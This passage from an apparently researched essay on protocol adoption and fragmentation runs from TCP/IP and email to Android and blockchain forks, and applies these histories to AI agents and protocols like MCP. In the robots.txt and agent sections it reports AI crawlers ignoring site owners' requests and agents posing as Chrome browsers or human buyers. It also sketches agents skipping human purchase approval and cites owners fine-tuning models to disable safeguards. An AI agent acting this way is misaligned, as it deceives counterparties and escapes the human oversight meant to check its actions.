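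Defaults probably mattered as much as any other factor. Congestion control comes with the operating system, and a handful of organisations decide what the main operating systems do. Very few people change it or know that they can. The website survey shows how much these few decisions matter. Of the sites on both lists, 12% had moved from BBR to CUBIC, and Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, hosted about three-quarters of those that had moved.

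The same survey found that departures are getting easier. QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, runs its congestion control in the application instead of the core of the operating system, which makes it easier for a company to write its own version. Mishra and colleagues tested 22 versions of standard algorithms in 11 QUIC programs, and several behaved quite differently from the originals. They also found that about 6% of the sites, all hosted by the content delivery company Akamai, used an algorithm that nobody outside Akamai had documented.

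### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Website owners have had less help from defaults. A crawler is a program that visits pages automatically, for instance to index them for a search engine or collect text for training an AI model. Since 1994, owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to list which parts of a site a particular crawler, or all crawlers, may visit. Many also ask crawlers to wait a minimum time between requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's main technical standards, made the format official in 2022.

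The standard specifies only how to write the request. A crawler that ignores the file fetches pages from an ordinary web server in the same way as one that reads it.

In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues tested how crawlers respond to robots.txt on a busy website at their university (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). They changed the file every two weeks. The first version restricted almost nothing, the second asked for 30 seconds between requests, the third closed everything except one folder to most crawlers, and the fourth closed the whole site to them. The scores below give the share of each crawler's behaviour that complied. Under the full ban, for example, a crawler scores 100% if it requests only robots.txt.

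| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey? | 30-second delay | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
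| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome | Various | Unknown | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Compliance fell as the requests became more demanding, from an average of 62% for the delay to 26% for the full ban. Even the 62% overstates how much the crawlers responded to the request, since many of them already waited 30 seconds before anyone asked.

Public promises made a difference. Kim and colleagues list 18 crawlers whose operators had promised to obey robots.txt, and 11 of them scored above 90% under the full ban. None of the 10 crawlers without a listed promise reached 40%. A company that names its crawler and makes a promise could damage its reputation by breaking it, which is something like Bicchieri's second condition. HeadlessChrome is only the label of a program-controlled browser that runs without a screen, so its scores damage nobody's reputation.

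The scores have some weaknesses. A program can pass itself off as a well-known crawler, so impostors may have committed some of the violations. Some crawlers also rarely check the file, and 15 of 47 never opened it during the full ban. An earlier, much smaller test cited by Kim and colleagues had more favourable results, with six of seven AI crawlers promising to obey and doing so. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) likewise says the research shows moderate compliance by AI crawlers overall and generally good behaviour by the major ones. All of these studies depend on crawlers identifying themselves. An agent that presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, as six of the 30 in the AI Agent Index did, would not show up as a crawler.

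Site owners, meanwhile, have been asking AI crawlers to stay out of more of their text. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment, reports how much of the text in large AI training collections was closed to AI crawlers by robots.txt. Between April 2023 and April 2024, that share rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, and to over a quarter on the most actively maintained sites. The proposal calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

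It also describes a change that may have weakened the norm. Search engines used to send sites visitors in return for crawling them. But in a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. If crawlers do bring fewer visitors, sites have more reason to keep them out, and crawler operators who want the text have more to gain by ignoring the request.

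### What this suggests for agents

The history of other protocols fits the same pattern. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008, RFC 5218) uses case studies to explain why only some protocols spread. Early on, it matters most that a protocol meets a real need and benefits its first users before everyone else has adopted it. Protocols succeed most easily when the people who have to do the work also gain the most.

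A common message format passes this test easily once some partners use it, but a cooperative norm fails because the agent that follows it does the work while others get the benefit. Thaler and Aboba also found that good technical design matters little at first, and that a protocol with security flaws can still become hugely popular if its designers can fix it later. An agent protocol could therefore dominate the market well before anyone has settled its safety rules.

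Congestion control got around the problem because it came with TCP, which users installed to reach the internet, so adopting it took no extra effort. Thaler and Aboba list freely available code among the things that help a protocol spread, often more than its technical merits do. People who copy working code usually copy its defaults too.

Agents could inherit safe conduct in a similar way. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the Index ran on three families of models, so a few developers set the starting behaviour of most popular products. If those models ask before risky actions and say that they are AIs, many agents will do the same because nobody has changed them. This doesn't require any supplier to check anything, and it probably offers more protection than compatibility pressure does. It also gives those developers a great deal of influence, since changing a default would alter many agents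 at once, as when Cloudflare's customers moved to CUBIC together.

But defaults last only where people have little reason to change them or find it hard. Most computer users never touch their congestion control, whereas the owner of a modified agent has already changed something. That owner may also have more to gain. An agent that ignores robots.txt can compare prices its competitors' agents never see, and one that poses as a human buyer may get replies from sales clerks who ignore machines. Google had to design a new algorithm and test it on its own servers before it could depart from the common rule, while the pump maker may only need to edit a few lines of its agent's instructions.

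## What kept documents, email and the internet on common standards?

Network effects helped TCP/IP, email and office document standards last, and these are the usual examples of standards that people kept because they needed to stay compatible. But the US government also paid for TCP/IP and ordered its first users to adopt it, and most of the world's documents followed the conventions of one company's word processor.

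### The switch of 1 January 1983

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began building in 1969. Its computers communicated through a protocol called NCP, which was unsuitable for the radio and satellite networks that ARPA built later. TCP/IP could connect all these networks because the Internet Protocol (IP) puts an address on each packet so that the packet can cross several networks.

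*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) gave every organisation on the ARPANET a little over a year to move from NCP to TCP/IP. New computers were to use only TCP/IP, while older ones could run both protocols for a time. Relay computers would pass mail, files and remote logins between machines that had no protocol in common. Postel estimated the load on these relays by multiplying the expected number of NCP-only machines by the expected number of TCP/IP-only machines.

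| Date in 1982 | NCP only | TCP/IP only | Both | Pairs needing a relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 178 | 2 | 20 | 356 |
| May | 135 | 25 | 60 | 3,375 |
| September | 85 | 45 | 100 | 3,825 |
| December | 20 | 70 | 155 | 1,400 |
| 31 December | 0 | 80 | 170 | 0 |

Postel called these figures speculative, but they show why it helps if many users support both standards during a change. If the first 200 machines had split evenly between the two protocols, with none running both, 10,000 pairs would have needed a relay.

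ARPA used both persuasion and blocking to move sites from NCP to TCP/IP. The two protocols' packets used different channel numbers, so the network could reject NCP and still carry TCP/IP. Cerf (1993) recalls in *How the Internet Came to Be* that the network stopped carrying NCP for one day in mid-1982, which caused an uproar among those who hadn't switched, and for two days that autumn. It stopped for good on 1 January 1983, though Chiappa (2018), an engineer, recalls in *Happy birthday, Internet!* that a few sites got extra time.

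ARPA ordered this change of standard. A site that switched early and alone would normally have lost contact with most other sites, but ARPA set a date after which the sites that had not switched would lose contact instead. It could do this because it controlled the network, which Cerf says had only a couple of hundred computers.

### How TCP/IP beat the official standard

For most of the 1980s, governments and large computer companies expected a different standard to win. In 1977, a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of networking standards for computers of every make. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history of the project, lists IBM, the European Economic Community and even the US Defense Department among OSI's supporters. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to specify OSI when buying new network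 products, according to *GOSIP Overview*.

The rule lasted less than five years. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, removed it and allowed agencies to choose internet standards. NIST's reason was that no single solution met all of the agencies' needs.

OSI's committees were slow, partly because any interested party could join and everyone had a business to protect. Computer scientists and telephone engineers disagreed about whether a network should set up a connection before sending data, so they included both designs, which made OSI larger and more complicated. Manufacturers also had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. TCP/IP was free, and so was working code for it. ARPA had paid for a version for the Unix operating system, which the University of California at Berkeley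 included in its own release of Unix. Companies such as Sun built products on that release.

Chiappa (2013), in a comment titled *OSI*, considers the IEEE Spectrum article's history accurate but thinks it dwells too much on committees. TCP/IP already had a community of users, and a bigger network gives each member more people to communicate with. It is hard to say how much of TCP/IP's victory this explains, because public money had paid for both its head start and its free code. The purchasing rule is still a useful test, because it could make an agency buy OSI equipment but couldn't give the agency anyone to reach with it. By January 1993 the internet had over 1.3 million computers, and no government office could have switched them all off for a day.

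Public money and an order to adopt it gave TCP/IP its first users, and network effects made its lead very hard to reverse. The packet and address formats stayed the same while engineers replaced the cables and radio links underneath, and programmers invented new uses, including the web, without asking anyone's permission.

### Why IPv6 is only halfway there

Those network effects have also held back an improvement that nearly every network engineer considers necessary. IPv4, the version of IP that spread worldwide, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers saw the shortage coming by 1990 and later designed IPv6, which has vastly more. They hoped to make it work directly with IPv4 but found no way, so a computer that has only IPv6 needs a translator to reach one that has only IPv4.

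Thirty years later, about half of the internet's users have IPv6. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who connect through IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026. The average across several sources was 43%, and national figures differed widely, with 73% in France and 4% in Egypt. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) gives a world figure of 42%, after weighting each country by its number of internet users.

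IPv6's share of traffic can be much lower than its share of users. China's government has promoted IPv6 for years, and 77% of the country's internet users had it by December 2025. But it carried only 35% of Chinese traffic in June 2026, according to 宫 (2026), *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, published by the news agency Xinhua. Of 5.3 million website hosts, 54% supported both IPv4 and IPv6 in August 2026, and the rest still had only IPv4, according to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*.

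*The Hidden Standards War* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2019) blames the slow adoption of IPv6 on how networks stay compatible during the change from IPv4. An operator that adopts IPv6 usually keeps running IPv4 too. It has to pay to maintain both, and its machines still need IPv4 addresses, whose shortage was the reason for moving. An operator that does nothing can still reach everyone and pays nothing extra, so each new adopter puts almost no pressure on the others to switch. Technology that lets many devices share one IPv4 address and a market in unused addresses have made waiting even easier.

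The operators that have moved to IPv6 mostly had reasons of their own. Reliance Jio, a new mobile network in India, needed many addresses and had no old equipment to protect. In Kuerbis and Mueller's model, by contrast, a company network with 10,000 users and 2% annual growth gains too little from moving to justify the cost. Many websites have IPv6 only because a hosting company such as Cloudflare turned it on for them. In November 2026 Google began offering a preview of computing clusters that run on IPv6 alone, because large AI systems can use up their private IPv4 addresses. Even these clusters reach older services through translation (Mitchell, 2026, *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine*).

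APNIC denies that the slow move from IPv4 to IPv6 is a failure, since operators that had invested in IPv4 sensibly wanted to get their money's worth. That is a fair defence of the operators, but it also explains how millions of sensible decisions can delay for decades a change that engineers wanted in the 1990s. Kuerbis and Mueller expected IPv4 and IPv6 to coexist for another 20 years, and nothing since 2019 suggests that they were too pessimistic.

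### How modified mail servers keep exchanging mail

The ARPANET switch also gave email its own protocol, SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol). Mail had previously been part of file transfer. Under SMTP, one server identifies itself to another, names the sender and recipients, and transmits the message. The receiving server answers each step with a numeric code for success or failure.

Email servers can run different software and still exchange mail because SMTP covers only how one server passes a message to another. Whoever runs a server decides everything else, including how to store messages, which ones to filter out and what the inbox looks like. Many universities adapted Sendmail, a free mail server that came with Berkeley Unix, to their own networks, and Google wrote its own software for Gmail. Programmers also followed Postel's advice to be strict about what they send and tolerant about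 what they accept, so a small mistake in one program rarely stopped the mail. For TCP/IP, Postel held "bake-offs" at which programmers sent awkward packets to each other's software until it could handle them.

SMTP's official rival was X.400, which the world's telephone authorities published in 1984 and which became OSI's mail standard. It had delivery receipts and could carry several kinds of content, while SMTP then handled only plain text. But its addresses were long, listing a country, a mail carrier and an organisation as well as a name, and its software was complicated and expensive. It survived mainly on networks whose operators could require it, such as military and aviation networks.

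Most office workers in the 1980s used commercial or in-house email systems, such as MCI Mail and cc:Mail, which generally reached only their own users. Gateways, which passed messages between mail systems, gradually connected them. In 1988, Vint Cerf set out to link the internet to commercial carriers, and by 1990 an experimental relay was passing messages between the internet and MCI Mail. Most US carriers had joined within about two years.

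Different mail systems could connect much more easily through internet mail than directly to each other. Linking every pair of ten systems takes 45 gateways, but connecting each one to internet mail takes only ten. Messages could lose their receipts or formatting when they passed through a gateway. As more of a company's mail went through one, the company had less reason to keep a different system behind it. Microsoft's Exchange server relied on X.400 when it came out in 1996, but in 2000 it made SMTP, the internet mail protocol, its main way of transferring messages.

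SMTP later gained many of the features it had lacked, without another switch-over day. MIME, introduced in 1992, turns pictures and accented letters into plain characters that even the oldest servers can pass on. A year later, ESMTP gave servers a way to check which extra features they shared. A newer server opens with the command EHLO instead of the original HELO. If the other server supports ESMTP, it replies with a list of its extra features; otherwise it returns an error and the first server starts again with HELO. The first company to install ESMTP could therefore still exchange email with everyone it had before, while relying on IPv6 alone would have cut the first company to try it off from nearly everyone.

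This tolerance of older servers weakens security. Servers have been able to encrypt SMTP connections since 1999, but many will send a message unencrypted if the receiving server doesn't offer encryption, because otherwise they couldn't deliver it. An attacker who can remove the offer in transit can then read the mail.

Of the three examples, email best supports the case for network effects, because no authority made the world use SMTP after ARPA's initial order. But email has become less decentralised than it looks. CircleID cites measurements from 2022 in which 45% of the records that tell senders where to deliver a domain's mail pointed to Google. A few large providers now have great influence over whose mail arrives, since they can reject a correctly formatted message because of a blacklist or a failed check on the sender.

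### Documents that had to look right in Word

Documents are harder to exchange than messages, because the recipient expects the same page breaks, tables and fonts and may want to edit the file and send it back. From the 1990s, people usually exchanged documents in Microsoft Word's .doc format, which stored them as binary data instead of readable text and closely reflected how Word handled them. Until Microsoft put the full specification online for everyone in 2008, rival programmers had to work out much of it by saving files in Word and studying the results.

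Network effects helped keep Word dominant, since anyone who received .doc files needed to open them. They explain less well how Word became dominant, because WordPerfect led before it. Liebowitz and Margolis, critics of the QWERTY story, argued in *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999) that Word won because reviewers thought it was better. Word could also open WordPerfect files, so users could switch without abandoning their old documents.

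Supporters of open standards tried to replace .doc with the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which came from the free office suite OpenOffice and became an ISO standard in 2006. Microsoft offered its own new format, Office Open XML (OOXML), the basis of today's .docx files. After an unsuccessful first vote, ISO approved OOXML in 2008 and rejected appeals from four countries, leaving two official standards for the same purpose.

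OOXML shows how much compatibility depended on imitating one company's products. The first version ran to about 6,000 pages and included a setting for spacing certain characters as Word 95 did, but didn't explain how Word 95 spaced them. Later versions gave more detail and moved such settings into a "transitional" variant, which Word still uses by default. Microsoft's spreadsheet, Excel, treats 29 February 1900 as a real date, although 1900 wasn't a leap year, because Microsoft wanted it to match Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet with the same mistake. Correcting it now would shift the dates in many files by a day.

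An open standard did not guarantee a faithful copy either. In 2009 Rob Weir, an IBM engineer who worked on ODF, passed spreadsheets between programs that supported the format. Excel showed the right numbers but dropped the formulas in files from other programs, so the totals no longer changed when someone edited a figure. ODF did not define how to write formulas until a later version, so each company could choose its own way. Rajiv Shah and Jay Kesan compared word processors at about the same time and found that formatting went missing or changed with both ODF and OOXML.

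A program can read every instruction in a document correctly and still get the layout wrong. If a computer doesn't have Calibri, Word's default font for years, and substitutes a font with slightly wider letters, words move to the next line and eventually to the next page. LibreOffice, which developers forked from OpenOffice in 2010, therefore comes with Carlito, a free font whose letters are exactly as wide as Calibri's. LibreOffice's developers can change the menus, the price and all of the code, but the page has to look the way it does in Word.

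Several governments have tried to break this dependence by requiring ODF. Massachusetts did so in 2005, but accepted OOXML as well two years later. The British government chose ODF in 2014 for documents people edit together. In 2025 Germany's IT Planning Council, which coordinates federal and state governments, set a goal of making it the standard for exchanging documents in public administration by 2027. These policies have had little visible effect on the wider market, where .docx remains the format most people expect. Microsoft Office has been able to save ODF files since 2009, so an office can comply and keep Word. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further and is moving about 30,000 workplaces to LibreOffice, though its staff will still have to open the .docx files that businesses send them.

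Documents stayed on a common standard mostly because one supplier, Microsoft, was dominant. Network effects made its dominance last, but they preserved Word's behaviour as the standard, including parts that nobody would have chosen for one.

### What carries over to agents

Mail servers are an encouraging precedent for modified agents. A pump maker can fine-tune its model as heavily as universities rewrote Sendmail, and suppliers can still read its orders as long as it doesn't change the code that sends them. Free, working code for a common protocol makes leaving that code unchanged the easy choice.

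It is harder to add a safety rule to a protocol that is already in use. Suppose a new version of the order format has a field for proof that a manager approved the purchase. Suppliers could make the field optional, as ESMTP does with its extra features. The new version would then spread without cutting anybody off, but a buyer could leave out the proof and lose nothing. If suppliers instead required the proof, the first to do so would lose every customer that hadn't upgraded. ARPA avoided this problem by making everyone move on the same day. A large manufacturer might be able to do the same with its suppliers, but nobody has that much control over agents in general.

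Conduct could also spread among agents the way Word's formatting spread to LibreOffice. If most firms test their agents against one company's popular product, they may copy its behavior even where no specification requires it. But they will copy only the behavior that affects what their partners receive. LibreOffice's developers matched the width of Calibri because users could see when a page came out wrong, but a firm that receives an order can't tell from it whether the buyer's agent skipped an approval.

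None of the three standards kept its users honest, either. Spammers follow SMTP as carefully as everyone else, because otherwise their mail wouldn't arrive.

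## Why did other standards split?

Unix, internet chat, Android and two cryptocurrencies all split, even though their users had good reasons to stay compatible. Some of those who left wanted to be incompatible, while others wanted a common standard but couldn't agree on whose it should be.

Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, separate these causes with a simple game between two firms. Each firm gains p units from using its own technology and c units if both firms use the same one. Suppose p is 3 and c is 2. A firm that switches to the other's technology loses 3 and gains 2, so both keep their own. Together they would earn 7 units on one technology and only 6 on two, but the firm that switched would get 2 instead of 3, and nothing in the game compensates it.

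If p is only 1, each firm would rather give way than stay incompatible, but would prefer the other to give way. When they choose at the same time without an agreement, one possible outcome is that each sticks to its own technology with probability (p + c) / 2c, here three-quarters. They then end up incompatible five times out of eight and earn an average of 1.5 units each, less than the 2 that even the firm giving way would get in a settlement.

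Firms with large networks often oppose compatibility, and for them c can be negative. When it is, smaller rivals keep trying to connect while the large firm keeps trying to shut them out.

Simcoe and Watson chose their cases as illustrations, and they know of no systematic count of how often such markets settle on a single standard. The cases can therefore explain how splits happen, but not how likely they are.

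### Unix vendors who wanted to be different

Unix is an operating system, the software that manages a computer's files and hardware and runs its other programs. AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1970s. An antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the computer business at the time, so it licensed the code for a small fee and offered no support. Users made their own improvements. In 1977 Bill Joy, a graduate student at Berkeley, released a set of additions that grew into BSD, the version of Unix that later included TCP/IP.

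A new settlement let AT&T sell computer products, and in 1983 it released a commercial version called System V. Sun Microsystems, which Joy had helped found, was already selling powerful desktop computers with a system based on BSD. Other manufacturers copied Sun's approach. Simcoe and Watson quote a list of more than 30 companies that sold some version of Unix in the early 1980s.

A manufacturer that added its own features to Unix gave customers a reason to choose its machines and made it harder for them to leave. But programmers had to adapt their software to each version, which made Unix as a whole less attractive. Each manufacturer kept the benefit of its own additions but suffered only part of the harm to Unix.

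The main repair was POSIX, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE first published in 1988. It lists functions that a program can expect from any conforming system, such as opening a file or starting another program. A programmer who used only those functions could move a program to another manufacturer's system with few changes. But POSIX didn't stop manufacturers from adding features, and programs that relied on those features were as hard to move as before.

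The manufacturers also divided into camps. When AT&T invested in Sun in 1987, rivals including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment feared that the two would control Unix. They founded a group to write a version without AT&T's code, and AT&T and Sun responded by forming their own group. The rivals' version failed commercially, and only Digital Equipment produced a complete implementation.

The two camps began working together in 1993 and eventually merged into The Open Group, which still certifies systems against a common Unix specification. By then their market's growth had slowed, Microsoft increasingly dominated desktop computers, and Linux had appeared as a free alternative. Simcoe and Watson think these outside threats helped end the dispute. Much of the consistency that programmers have today came from Linux, which follows POSIX closely and has replaced most of the manufacturers'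 versions.

### Chat networks that closed

Instant messaging started without a common standard. In the late 1990s the largest network was AOL Instant Messenger. Microsoft and smaller companies tried to connect their own chat programs to it, and AOL blocked every attempt it hadn't permitted. In 2001 US regulators approved AOL's merger with Time Warner only after AOL agreed not to offer advanced services such as video chat until it had opened its directory of who was online to rivals. Several networks then agreed to connect.

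XMPP was an open chat protocol that worked much like email. Anyone could run a server, and people on different servers could chat with each other, which is called federation. Google Talk adopted XMPP, and Google promoted it as a way for people to choose a provider without losing contact with their friends. In 2013 Google began replacing Talk with Hangouts, which did not connect to other companies' servers.

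The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, complained that Google's users got no warning. Their contacts on other XMPP servers stopped appearing as available. Google's manager for the service told The Verge that dropping XMPP had been a difficult decision, Digital Trends reported. The company cited new technical demands. EFF replied that Google could have published the new protocol and let others use it.

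Google's motives are hard to establish, but a large provider has the advantage when it leaves a shared standard. Suppose 90 out of 100 people use one provider and the other ten run their own servers. If the provider disconnects, each of its users loses ten contacts, while each outsider loses 90. The outsiders then have far more reason to open an account with the provider than its users have to leave. Google gained full control over its chat service, and its users lost some contacts and much of their freedom to choose another provider.

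Messaging stayed split as people moved to WhatsApp, Apple's iMessage and other closed services, though WhatsApp's engineers had started from modified XMPP software. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, eventually required WhatsApp to let rival messaging apps connect for free. To qualify, an app must serve EU users and encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them.

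This obligation has applied since March 2024. After more than three years of preparation, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced in *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) that European users would soon be able to chat with people on two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Group chats followed in December 2026, and only BirdyChat, now called Balsio, supports them so far. Stan (2026) points out in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* that Meta has still named only two partners, neither a major rival.

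Users have to switch the feature on, and they have little reason to if hardly anyone they know uses Balsio. They can also install several chat apps for free, so most people already have another way to reach friends who aren't on WhatsApp. The law has opened a connection between networks, but it came long after people had settled into closed ones, and it can't make people use the connection.

### Android and the price of Google's apps

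Google publishes Android's core code, so any manufacturer may copy and change it. But to license the Play Store and Google's other apps, a manufacturer has to show that its device passes Google's compatibility tests. The tests check, among other things, that the functions app developers rely on behave as expected. Samsung's phones can therefore have redesigned menus and still run the same apps as other manufacturers' phones.

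Google's contracts used to go further. According to *Google Android* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, manufacturers could get licences to install Google Search and the Play Store only if they entered anti-fragmentation agreements, which barred them from selling any device with an unapproved version of Android. A company that made phones with Google's apps could not sell even one tablet with a modified version.

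Amazon made no such promise when it forked Android for its Kindle Fire tablet in 2011. Its version, Fire OS, let Amazon promote its own books, films and app store. But it lacked the Play Store, and apps that relied on Google services such as maps needed changes. Amazon also had trouble finding other companies to make Fire OS devices. The European Commission found that Google's agreements had prevented several large manufacturers from doing so.

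In 2018 the Commission ruled that Google had abused its dominant position through the agreements and other contract terms, and fined it €4.34 billion. A lower court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022 because it rejected the part of the case about sharing advertising revenue. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's final appeal. It confirmed that the agreements could limit the market for incompatible versions of Android, and that the lower court was entitled to reject Google's justifications for them.

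Project DISCO, a blog run by an industry association that Google belongs to, defends the agreements. It argues that fragmentation had already ruined Unix and Symbian, an earlier phone system, and that open-source software is especially vulnerable because anyone can change it. The history of Unix supports this concern, but Google could have kept testing the phones that carried its store without restricting what else their manufacturers sold. After the 2018 decision, Google began letting manufacturers sell modified versions of Android in Europe alongside approved ones, and Android has not fragmented there.

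Huawei left Google's Android because the US government restricted American companies from supplying it in May 2019, and its new phones lost access to the Play Store. Huawei developed its own system, HarmonyOS, which could run Android apps until a new version dropped support for them in 2024. By early 2024, HarmonyOS had about a sixth of smartphone sales in China, where phones had never depended on the Play Store. Outside China, where customers expected Google's apps, Huawei's phone sales collapsed. Huawei gained independence from an American supplier, and neither HarmonyOS nor Amazon's system has returned to Google's Android.

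### Blockchains that split over a principle

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers. Some of these computers, called miners, compete to add the next batch of transactions, or block, by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. The winner earns new coins. Every computer checks each block against the rules in its software and rejects any that break them. Network effects are very strong because a coin is of little use unless other people accept it.

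Ethereum is a blockchain that can also run programs. In 2016 its users put money into the DAO, a crowdfunding scheme made of such programs, and in June an attacker exploited a flaw in one of them to take about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. The programs had run as written. Some users wanted to change Ethereum's software to erase the attacker's transactions. Others replied that "code is law" and that nobody should rewrite the record. The network split when the change took effect on 20 July 2016. The version with the change kept the name Ethereum, and the version without it became Ethereum Classic.

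Both networks had the same software and history up to that day, so everyone who owned coins before the split now had the same number on each. *Stick a fork in it*, by Kiffer, Levin and Mislove, compares the two records over the following nine months. Ethereum Classic lost about 90% of its computers at once. The puzzle was still as difficult as before, so the few remaining miners took more than 20 minutes on average to add a block, when the target was 14 seconds. The difficulty took two days to adjust. Some miners then apparently changed their minds and came back.

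Copying the accounts also caused a security problem. A payment on one network was often valid on the other, so someone could rebroadcast it there and move the owner's second set of coins. Ethereum Classic added protection against this in January 2017.

Bitcoin split in August 2017 over how large its blocks should be. Blocks were full, and fees rose when many people wanted to make payments. One side wanted larger blocks to keep ordinary payments cheap, while the other wanted to handle small payments outside the record and keep blocks small so that ordinary people could still store all of it. Supporters of larger blocks copied the record and started Bitcoin Cash.

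The same machines can mine both Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, so miners can switch to whichever pays better. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash*, calculated how miners should divide between the two. Because both networks pay the same number of coins per block and aim for a block every ten minutes, miners earn equally on both when Bitcoin Cash has k / (1 + k) of the total computing power, where k is the value of one Bitcoin Cash coin in bitcoins. At the prices in Spark's *Bitcoin vs Bitcoin Cash* (2026), about $193 for Bitcoin Cash and $60,200 for Bitcoin, the formula gives Bitcoin Cash a 0.3% share, and the measured share was 0.4%.

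Spark sells Bitcoin payment software and so benefits if Bitcoin succeeds, but other figures from 2026 are similar to its own. Kryptex's *BCH mining pool* recorded 6 exahashes per second (6 billion billion puzzle attempts) for Bitcoin Cash in April. ForkLog's *Bitcoin Hashrate Declines by Nearly 6% Over the Quarter* reported 1,004 exahashes per second for Bitcoin, so Bitcoin Cash had 0.6% of the two networks' combined computing power.

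The shares below are of each pair of networks combined.

| Smaller network | Period | Computing power | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | First nine months | About 9% | 29%, falling to 17% |
| Bitcoin Cash | June 2026 | 0.4% | About 1.5% |

Bitcoin Cash did get cheap payments. Spark puts its average fee at less than half a cent, compared with 20 to 80 cents for Bitcoin. But few people use it, so its blocks are almost empty. A network with little computing power is also less secure, because a miner can more easily gain control of over half of that power, then take back a payment and spend the same coins again. Kwon and colleagues found that for a few days in October 2017 only five miners were working on Bitcoin Cash, and two of them produced about 70% of its blocks. Ethereum Classic suffered several attacks of this kind in 2019 and 2020.

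Neither pair has reunited, and Bitcoin Cash split again in November 2018. Network effects kept both breakaway currencies small but did not make their supporters give up.

### When a group of modified agents might leave

A group loses little by leaving a standard when its members deal mostly with one another, like the cluster of companies in the earlier example. American railways had at least 23 track gauges in the 1860s. New lines usually matched their neighbours, so trains ran freely within a region, but workers had to move freight between wagons at its borders. These transfers cost more as long-distance traffic grew. In May and June 1886, the Southern railways converted about 13,000 miles of track to fit the Northern network. According to Simcoe and Watson, a cartel got reluctant lines in the deep South to join by convincing them that all their neighbours would switch.

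Agents that work inside one company, or for an industry whose software comes from one supplier, could form a similar region. They could use a private message format and translate only the messages they exchange with outsiders. They could also drop a norm such as human approval, since most of their partners would have dropped it too. Growing trade with outsiders would give them a reason to return to the common format, but it would restore the norm only if those outsiders could tell that the agents had dropped it.

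The pump maker is too small to gain by cutting others off, but a company whose agents handle most of an industry's orders might. In a similar case in June 2026, the European Union ordered Meta to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for free within five working days while it completed an antitrust investigation (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. A modified agent could follow every shared protocol and norm and still lose its partners because the network's owner preferred its own agents.

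Governments can also force a split. If a government bars its companies from using another country's models or services, their agents have to find replacements, however expensive, as Huawei did. Once the two sides can no longer trade, neither loses anything more by changing its protocol. Even if trade continues in a common format, governments may demand different safety conventions. One might require every agent to disclose that it is an AI, while another requires it to register with the authorities. Only agents that work in both countries would have to follow both sets of rules.

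Leaving is also easier when the group can take much of the old network with it. Fire OS could run many existing Android apps, and Bitcoin Cash began with a copy of every Bitcoin balance. Modified agents could also take a lot with them, because anyone can copy open-weight models, published protocols, and much of the code that connects agents to tools. A group that forked MCP could keep using existing tools as long as its version stayed close to the original. But copying a network doesn't guarantee that other people will support the new version. Bitcoin Cash has only about 1.5% as many transactions as Bitcoin.

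People may also leave because they disagree about what the rules are for. Ethereum made another incompatible change in November 2016 to prevent a kind of attack, and Ethereum Classic made a similar one in January 2017. Each change briefly produced two competing records. Kiffer and colleagues report that the losing branch ended after 86 blocks (about 20 minutes at the normal rate) in the first case and 3,583 blocks (about 14 hours) in the second. Hardly anyone had a reason to defend the old version. After the DAO theft, by contrast, each side thought the other had misunderstood the purpose of a blockchain, and Ethereum Classic continued despite losing 90% of its computers.

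Owners of modified agents could disagree in similar ways. Some will see human approval as necessary protection, and others as a delay that a reliable agent doesn't need. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable safeguards, so quite a few owners probably already reject some of the original developers' rules.

But a disagreement over conduct doesn't have to split an agent protocol the way it split Ethereum. Ethereum's computers check every block, so people who disagreed about the stolen money could not keep using the same record. Agent protocols mostly don't check conduct, so owners who require approval and owners who don't can keep exchanging messages. The norm can therefore break down without any visible split.

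If the protocol required proof of approval, owners who objected would have a reason to fork it and remove the requirement. A group of companies that traded mainly among themselves would lose very little by doing so.

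## Which protocols do AI agents use today, and how firmly?

A group that forks a protocol loses access to whatever it can reach only through the original. For MCP, that means many tools and data sources, and for A2A it means other companies' agents. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and Google published A2A in April 2025, so neither has had decades to become hard to leave, as email did.

### One tool call over MCP

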